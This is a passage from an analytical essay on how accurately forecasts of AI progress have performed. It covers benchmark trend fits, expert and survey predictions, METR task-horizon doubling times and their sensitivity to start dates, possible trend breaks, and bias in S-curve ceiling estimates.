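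Bajarin's review also includes forecasts that were too high. In one survey, technology executives expected almost every company to be using AI by the end of 2024, but later surveys found only 30 percent using it in production that year and 39 percent in 2025. Infrastructure spending grew faster than forecasters expected, while business adoption grew more slowly. Capacity also grew much faster than use in the telecom boom, though chip shortages and rising AI revenue distinguish the current situation from the glut of unused fibre in 2001.

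Recent errors in spending forecasts have gone in both directions. Analysts expected Microsoft to spend $50.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, but it spent $45.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. That was 11 percent less than expected, while the four companies' January plans were too low by about as much.

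## How well have fitted trends predicted benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to one AI model after another. Most scores are percentages, so an exponential trend would soon pass 100%. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve instead, which rises slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the maximum.

Early work predicted scores from training compute. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen found that compute could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods. Some use a model's release date instead of compute, and some first predict the model's general capability.

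### From a release date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues measured general capability in two ways. One is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The other, PC-1, is the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. With Elo ratings, the forecast has two steps:

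rating = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + d × rating)))

Putting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = (c + ad) + bd × date

The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds of solving a task, rises linearly over time, so a benchmark forecast depends on an estimated slope, just as a forecast of training compute does.

Splitting the forecast into two steps lets each use different data. The line in the first step is fitted only to models that set a record when they came out, because the aim is to forecast the best model. The curve in the second step can also use weaker models, since the relationship between general capability and benchmark score should be the same for them.

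The length of the window of past data still affects the first step. In Pimpale and colleagues' data on AI agents, seven models had a higher rating than every earlier one. The highest rating rose by 83 points a year from the first of these models, dated March 2022, to the last, OpenAI's o1, dated December 2024. Over the last six months of that period, it rose at a rate of 136 points a year.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, the first of the seven models solved 5 percent and o1 solved 34 percent. A rough calculation from the same table, with the curve drawn through those two results, gives about 55 percent in January 2026 if the slower growth in ratings continues and 68 percent if the faster growth does. The lower figure is close to the 54 percent that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for agents with simple supporting software.

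### The backtest on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues chose between the six methods by backtesting them on 38 models released between March 2023 and September 2024, using six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. The period used for fitting grew from about nine months to a little over a year.

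The table gives the typical error in percentage points, counting only models that set a record.

| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release dates worked well, probably because newer models benefit from more compute and better algorithms. PC-1 gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model has one.

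These errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and few models set records in them. The researchers also picked the best of six methods on the same data they used to measure its error, which tends to make the error look smaller. An error of 8 to 10 points is fairly large over a few months, and the paper doesn't compare it with the error from assuming that the best score stays the same.

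### The forecasts for early 2026

The real forecasts, published in February 2025, covered SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents with simple supporting software and for the best agents anyone had reported.

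At about the same time, 421 people answered a survey about the scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Fitted trend, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
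| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (simple software only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted trend was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points (about six tasks) too low on Cybench. It was also much too low on RE-Bench, but that comparison is unfair. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for only eight models, all run with little effort to get the best performance, and warned that the forecast might be too conservative. The final RE-Bench score also covers only five of the seven tasks.

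They also estimated when a model would match the human experts on RE-Bench. Their central date was December 2026, about a year too late, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside the interval, but this was likely because the interval spanned nearly eight years. They calculated the interval by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data, which allows for uncertainty about the slope but not for a structural break.

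Pimpale and colleagues had already written that their forecasts could be too low because reasoning models might break the trend. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through more training, while o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which use extra computing to work through a problem before answering.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in a different test. It combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the ECI, and fitted a trend to the best models up to September 2024. Extending that trend slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The researchers had deliberately chosen a cutoff just before those models arrived, which made the test harder than a randomly chosen date would have.

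### Why benchmark records are so short

Forecasters have successfully extended much longer records. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted, in 1995, that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. They had about thirty years of ratings and were forecasting only two years ahead. The ratings also had no maximum score, so the same scale worked for weak and strong programs.

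Most AI benchmarks have a maximum score, and models now reach it within years or even months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent at launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If the logarithm of the odds had risen steadily between those dates, the score would have passed 50 percent after about six months and 90 percent after about eleven, leaving almost none of the rise to forecast for anyone who waited for a year of data.

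The first few scores are also the least informative. Most models score close to zero on a new, difficult benchmark. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat there, so large differences in capability hardly change the score. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how difficult the newest benchmarks are. A forecaster who relies on these estimates would underestimate how quickly models will progress.

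#### Flawed tasks

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the corrected set that Epoch AI published in June 2026 has 43. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. The corrections may account for some of the rise from 5 to nearly 98 percent, but they could hardly explain most of it.

Errors in a benchmark can also lower the highest score a model can get. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 percent.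 The fitted trend and the survey median were both higher than that, and Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a maximum of 100 percent.

This could explain why SWE-bench Verified was the benchmark on which both forecasts were too high, but the evidence is mixed. Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that errors had held scores down to about 80 percent, because other analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10 percent of the problems. Between them, models had solved 87 percent of the problems, so 84 percent can't be a strict limit. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have helped them pass even a faulty test.

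#### Changing tasks

Some benchmarks change while people are forecasting them. OSWorld tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and about 10 percent of them depend on live data from the web. The survey's median forecast was 60 percent and the best score was 72.6 percent, but nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the changes to the tasks.

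Scores can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 solved about 24 percent of FrontierMath problems, while the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7 percent. If the first score in a short series comes from one tester and the last from another, the difference between testers becomes part of the estimated growth.

### Human forecasts

The survey's median was more accurate than the fitted trend on RE-Bench and slightly less accurate on the other two benchmarks for which both forecasts existed. On FrontierMath, the median was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Respondents could also give 80 percent intervals, and about 81 percent of the 684 intervals for benchmark scores contained the outcome, compared with only 58 percent of those for AI companies' revenue. The benchmark intervals look well calibrated, but they cover only five outcomes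 and so amount to only five tests.

FrontierMath also shows how one new data point can change a short series. Within about a month of the benchmark's launch, o3 raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 percent above it. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected more than 50 percent and later thought he had read too much into o3's jump.

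*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, made a similar overestimate. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the best score by then was 74.5 percent.

Other groups expected much slower progress. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probabilities each group assigned to what later happened.

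| AI result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasters' predictions, but no more accurate than the trend algorithm. Most of these questions were about subjects other than AI, such as energy and nuclear weapons. The simple algorithms did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly, so the result doesn't show that extending trends is more accurate than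 human judgment for forecasting benchmarks.

A later panel made a similar error. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute will count that score as the minimum result for 2026, although later problem sets may be harder.

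A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems. Two more solved problems would therefore have been enough to make the experts' 14 percent a serious underestimate.

### Did long, slow histories cause the errors?

These forecasts cover eleven measures of AI progress, counting Ho and colleagues' combined scale as one. They were too low on eight and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. The final survey median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath. On RE-Bench, the survey was close but the fitted trend was too low.

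The eleven measures probably amount to only two or three independent cases, too few to establish that benchmark forecasts are usually too low. One group of people made all four forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and all four missed the same rapid improvement in language models. Most of the other measures depend on reasoning models that the same few companies began releasing in late 2024.

Forecasters may have expected slow progress because they had a long history of slow progress in mind. That history would have been of AI in general or of some older test, because the benchmarks themselves were new. MATH came out in 2021, a year before the tournament, and LiveCodeBench Pro was less than a year old when the experts made their forecasts.

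The reasons people gave for their forecasts suggest other causes. A few dozen survey respondents explained their answers on Cybench. According to Epoch AI's review, those whose forecasts were too low tended to focus on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from an outdated score of 55 percent, because the organisers added o3's 72 percent only after the survey opened.

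One forecast looks like the continuation of a long trend. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected METR's 80 percent task horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven months. Ho and colleagues report that Kwa and colleagues (2025) found the same doubling time in METR's data from before a possible acceleration in 2024. The match could be a coincidence, since many combinations of reasons could lead to the same forecast.

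None of these studies separates anchoring on a long history from the other causes. Researchers could do so by showing groups of forecasters different lengths of the same benchmark's history and comparing their predictions.

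## How much do AI capability trends change with the start date?

METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving depends heavily on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR published revised task horizons and fitted trends to them from three start dates. The task horizon doubled every 196.5 days in the data since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

### How METR measures a task horizon

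METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. The current set has 228 tasks, and the longest take a person more than 20 hours.

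An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR fits h and β to the passes and failures. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent task horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80 percent task horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is a little over one hour.

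The task horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

METR calculates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, using the models that set a record when they came out. It does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They do not challenge that finding.

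### What goes into the three fits

The table compares doubling times on METR's earlier set of 170 tasks with those on its current set. The intervals in brackets come from METR, which gives none for two of the fits on the current tasks.

| Data since | Models in the current fit | Doubling time in days, earlier tasks | Doubling time in days, current tasks | Yearly factor, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
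| 2019 | 14 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9 |
| 2024 | At most 10 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 |

The longest fit uses fourteen models. METR measured eleven of them on its current tasks and carried over the horizons of the other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, from the earlier set. Those three are the only models covering the first four years. METR does not say how many models are in the fit since 2024, but there are at most ten, because one of the eleven is GPT-4, from March 2023. METR first suggested a speed-up in its original 2025 report, when only six data points supported it, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

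Changing the tasks made the trend about 20 percent faster in the two shorter fits. GPT-4's horizon is 35 percent shorter on the current tasks than on the old ones, and GPT-5's is 55 percent longer, so the line between them is steeper. The fit since 2019 hardly changed, partly because its three oldest points stayed the same.

METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and attempts. The intervals show how much the doubling time might differ with another set of tasks, but they don't account for chance in which models companies released. If an unusually good model raises the record and later models build on it, the gain is a permanent shock of the kind in the random-walk formula.

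*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists four horizons that we can use to estimate those shocks: 4 minutes in March 2023, 40 minutes in December 2024, 3 hours in August 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. Fitting a constant growth rate to these values gives a K of about 0.7, more than twice the figure for computing hardware. This estimate is rough because it uses only four values, and some of the noise may be measurement error or a real change in growth.

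With a K of 0.7 and less than two years of data, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2024 is at least as wide as 66 to 136 days. That includes the 130.8 days from the fit since 2023, but not 196.5 days, unless the noise is larger than estimated here.

#### A low starting point

The fit since 2024 also starts after a year in which the measured horizon barely grew. On the current tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a later version reached 3.6 minutes that November. GPT-4o reached only about 5 minutes in May 2024. At the long-run rate, the horizon would have been about 16 minutes by then.

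Even if growth had only caught up with the old trend afterwards, a line starting in 2024 would have shown an acceleration. Moving the start date by just fourteen months greatly changes the doubling time calculated between single models. It was 151 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, but 93 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5.

However, catching up can't explain all of the growth. At the long-run rate, horizons would have risen from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about 113 minutes by November 2025, but Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly three times that.

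### Two years of growth from one model

The next table extends each fit from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Its first two dates are those of two of the later models METR has measured.

| Date | At the rate since 2019 | At the rate since 2023 | At the rate since 2024 | METR's later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 8.6 hours | 10.8 hours | 15.2 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
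| End of 2026 | 22 hours | 45 hours | 124 hours | |
| November 2027 | 70 hours | 255 hours | 1,600 hours | |

The forecasts for November 2027 are just under two, a little over six and 40 working weeks of 40 hours each. The longest is 23 times the shortest, though all three start from the same model. Even the interval for the fit since 2023 alone is wide, from about 125 to 600 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, had to choose between these trends in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She knew that growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. This adjustment was small, leaving her median close to the end-of-2026 figure at the rate since 2019 and her 80th percentile below the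 figure at the rate since 2023. Seven weeks later, she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

#### Comparing the lines with later models

Both measurements in the table are above all three lines, and closest to the fastest. But they don't show which line is right, because the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes all three forecasts for February.

METR also corrected its method in March 2026 by removing a penalty that had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR (2026) reports that this lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 does not. Lowering the starting value by the full 20 percent would lower every forecast in the table by the same percentage, putting the two measurements even further above the lines.

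Other reasonable choices have the opposite effect. If METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human completion times lowers it to about 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain. Both figures are below the forecast based on the trend since 2023 and close to the forecast based on the trend since 2019. The three forecasts for February differ by only two and a half hours, so the method of analysis matters more than the choice of trend.

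Adding later models has barely changed the fits. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full record and 129 days since 2023, based on 26 models. The 129-day figure is almost the same as in January, despite the correction and the new models.

### What the task set can't measure

#### Too few long tasks

METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate a horizon well, it needs some tasks that a model usually fails, but no task is longer than 30 hours. The current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. It uses estimates for the rest, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

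With so few hard tasks, easy ones can affect the result in odd ways. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better.

These problems have grown as models improved. METR (2026) puts the usual error in its time horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and says the error is larger for recent models. On the earlier tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

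Errors in the horizons have a fairly small effect on the doubling time. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 36 percent shorter, a line drawn from the start of 2024 to that model would have a doubling time about 9 percent longer. An error that changed every model's horizon by the same percentage would not change the doubling time, because it would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

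*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and included the failed attempts that METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised the task horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, which could also change the doubling time.

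#### The easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether longer tasks are harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty generally rose with length, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

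The leading models' horizons passed through most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Trends starting in 2023 or 2024 might therefore overstate progress, because part of their growth would come from the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this, and another of their results makes it less likely. When they estimated each model's general ability and rescaled it, the values almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so its horizons seem to follow ability and largely miss the jump that the easy stretch would cause. More accurate horizons could show even faster growth around 2024, but the same amount of growth would reflect a smaller gain in ability.

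#### Longer and less tidy work

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

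METR's original graph showed a doubling time of about seven months, but the same article gives it as four months, which is close to the fit since 2023. The two figures are easy to confuse when a doubling time is given without a start date.

Data from real work give a much lower time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This calculation is very rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, but it implies a doubling time of about five months, which is between the doubling times from METR's fits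 to data since 2023 and since 2019.

Naam reads OpenAI's data more pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that the 80 percent horizon on these tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His comparison covers only four months and uses a stricter success rate, so it may not conflict with the calculation from March. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed the work they gave agents as the agents improved. That could hide or exaggerate progress.

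### Was 2024 a structural break?

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to check for a break without relying on METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues estimate capability from ordinary benchmark scores, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. They estimate all three together from 1,324 scores. Because easy and hard benchmarks overlap, the scale can follow progress beyond the point where any one test stops being useful. Neither dates nor training compute enter the calculation, so a change in growth can't come from an assumption about either.

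The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into task horizons translates this into horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. That is close to METR's fit since 2023, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons.

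Epoch AI later found that the best score on the index had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's task horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

The faster growth on the index has continued. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two versions may not be fully comparable, but neither suggests a return to the earlier rate.

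#### Applying the break-even rule

Under the break-even rule, older data help only if the change in growth is small compared with the noise. The index grew by 14 points a year after a 90 percent acceleration, which implies about 7.4 points a year before it, a rise of 6.6. With two years of data on each side of the break, the break-even shift equals K, so older data would improve the forecast only if random shocks were larger than about 6.6 points in a typical year. Shocks that large seem unlikely in a series that grows by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is only about seven points wide, so the shorter window looks better for the index.

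The result for task horizons depends on the estimate of the break. Both rows use K = 0.7 and data from February 2019 to November 2025.

| Estimate of the break | Rise in yearly log growth | Break-even rise | Better window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024, from METR's fits | At least 1.6 | 0.6 | Data since the break |
| October 2024, from Epoch AI's 40 percent | About 0.5 | 0.7 | All data |

The rise in the first row is growth since 2024 minus growth over the full record. The full record includes the fast years, so the true difference from the earlier years would be larger. But the low starting point makes growth since 2024 look faster, and the rule assumes that nobody chose the break because growth after it looked fast. In the second row, the rise is smaller and the period is shorter, and the extra precision from older data outweighs the bias they add.

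This much noise also means that a break in the trend takes longer to confirm. Suppose growth doubled from the long-run rate after five years of steady progress. With K at 0.7, the expected difference would reach twice its standard error after about a year and a half of new data, when a forecaster would still detect it only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require more than four years of new data. Forecasters may be able to detect a break sooner with an index that combines many benchmarks, if averaging the tests reduces the noise.

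#### The case for a new training method

The best reason to trust the recent trend is a change in how companies train AI. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a good result. This gives a forecaster a reason to start around 2024 that doesn't depend on how fast scores grew afterwards. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's main tasks are of this kind. Two series built from different tests both sped up in 2024, and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored above even the fastest of METR's three trends.

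OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, in December 2024, several months after the break that Epoch AI found in its index. Estimates of break dates are often off by more than that, so the gap is a minor problem for the argument.

A real change in method could still speed up growth only temporarily. Companies began by using a small share of their computing for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share very quickly. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. If so, the trend fitted to data since 2024 would describe a real boom but predict 2028 poorly, just as the emissions trend of the early 2000s predicted 2018 poorly.

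#### The case for a short, noisy stretch

Even if every measurement is correct, the 88.6-day doubling time may be unreliable. It is based on at most ten models over less than two years, and the period starts after a stretch of almost no growth. A revision of the tasks alone shortened it from 109 days to 89. The two later models don't add much evidence, because METR can't measure either of them precisely. After the release of Opus 4.6, Lee wrote that the apparent acceleration of recent months might be only a statistical artefact.

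The index is also not fully independent of METR's series, because both follow the same few companies' models and one unusually successful generation would raise both. Epoch AI's 40 percent acceleration in the task horizons is also far smaller than a comparison of METR's fits suggests. It would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, while METR's fit since 2024 gives three months.

The sceptical argument is much stronger against the 88.6-day figure than against the claim that growth has accelerated at all. The fit since 2023 includes both the slow year and the fast growth that followed, and its result is close to what Ho and colleagues found with other benchmarks. Averaging the growth rates of METR's three fits gives a doubling time of about 125 days, nearly the same as the fit since 2023.

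#### A possible second break in October 2025

The growth rate may have changed again. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's November 2026 findings from an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI in their own work.

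Estimates of recent acceleration also depend on the baseline period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR compared recent growth with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's analysis places much of that period in the fast stretch after the 2024 break. A forecaster who dates the acceleration to 2024 therefore counts as fast growth some of the months that a forecaster who dates it to late 2025 uses as the slower baseline.

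The finding also depends on models the public can't use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. The difference matters for forecasts because after a single jump the old growth rate still applies from a higher level, as it did for internet traffic after 1996. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check which explanation fits better.

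## Can a short series show whether growth will speed up or level off?

Usually it can't, because a short series often fits an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and an S-shaped curve, on which growth slows towards a ceiling. METR's three fits give different growth rates for task horizons, but all are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so all assume that growth continues at a constant percentage rate. A forecaster could instead fit either of the other two curves.

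Suppose a quantity has these invented values over seven years: 9, 22, 44, 80, 145, 290 and 710. The table compares three curves fitted to the logarithms of these values. The S-shaped (logistic) curve has a ceiling of 3,000. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 1.13 years and each later doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before.

| Curve | Typical error on the seven values | Year 7 | Year 9 | Year 11 | Year 13 |
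|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11% | 600 | 1,550 | 2,460 | 2,850 |
| Exponential | 10% | 640 | 2,580 | 10,300 | 41,500 |
| Accelerating | 11% | 700 | 3,980 | 29,200 | 301,000 |

The three curves fit about equally well, but six years after the last value the highest forecast is more than 100 times the lowest.

Telling the curves apart requires detecting a change in the growth rate, which is harder than estimating the rate itself. One way is to compare average growth in the two halves of the window. With K = 0.3 and six yearly changes, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.24. On the accelerating curve, average log growth rises from 0.64 a year in the first half to 0.75 in the second, which is less than half a standard error.

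The seven values also give little indication of where a ceiling might be. A ceiling of 30,000 fits them slightly better than one of 3,000, and no ceiling fits better still.

### Why early ceilings come out too low

Marketing researchers met this problem when they forecast sales of new products. They often use the Bass model, in which

new buyers = (p + qN/m) × (m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have already bought the product, and m is the ceiling, the number who ever will. (Elsewhere, m is the length of the window.) The coefficient p describes people who buy on their own initiative, and q describes people who imitate earlier buyers.

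Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed total. When they refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later data each time, each 10 percent rise in the observed total came with a rise of about 5 percent in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10 percent in q. If that relationship held while the observed total doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by over 40 percent.

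They then simulated data from the Bass model and found shifts of about the same size, so the estimates can shift even when the model is correct. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The bias depends on how noisy the data are, how many data points there are, and how far the last one is from the true ceiling. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates shift more.

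They blame data that contain too little information to estimate all the parameters. The proportional growth rate on a logistic curve with ceiling L is k(1 − y/L), so when y has reached 5 percent of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only a twentieth. Noise can easily hide a change that small or imitate a much larger one. A low ceiling can also fit well if the forecaster pairs it with faster early growth and an earlier turning point. If the last few values happen to be low, the best-fitting curve may level off just above them.

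Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias in 10,000 simulated logistic series of 50 values each, with noise of about 10 percent. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, a fitting method suited to the noise gave a median estimate that was only 40 percent of the true ceiling. Nonlinear least squares, a standard method, gave a median of about 70 percent, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve.

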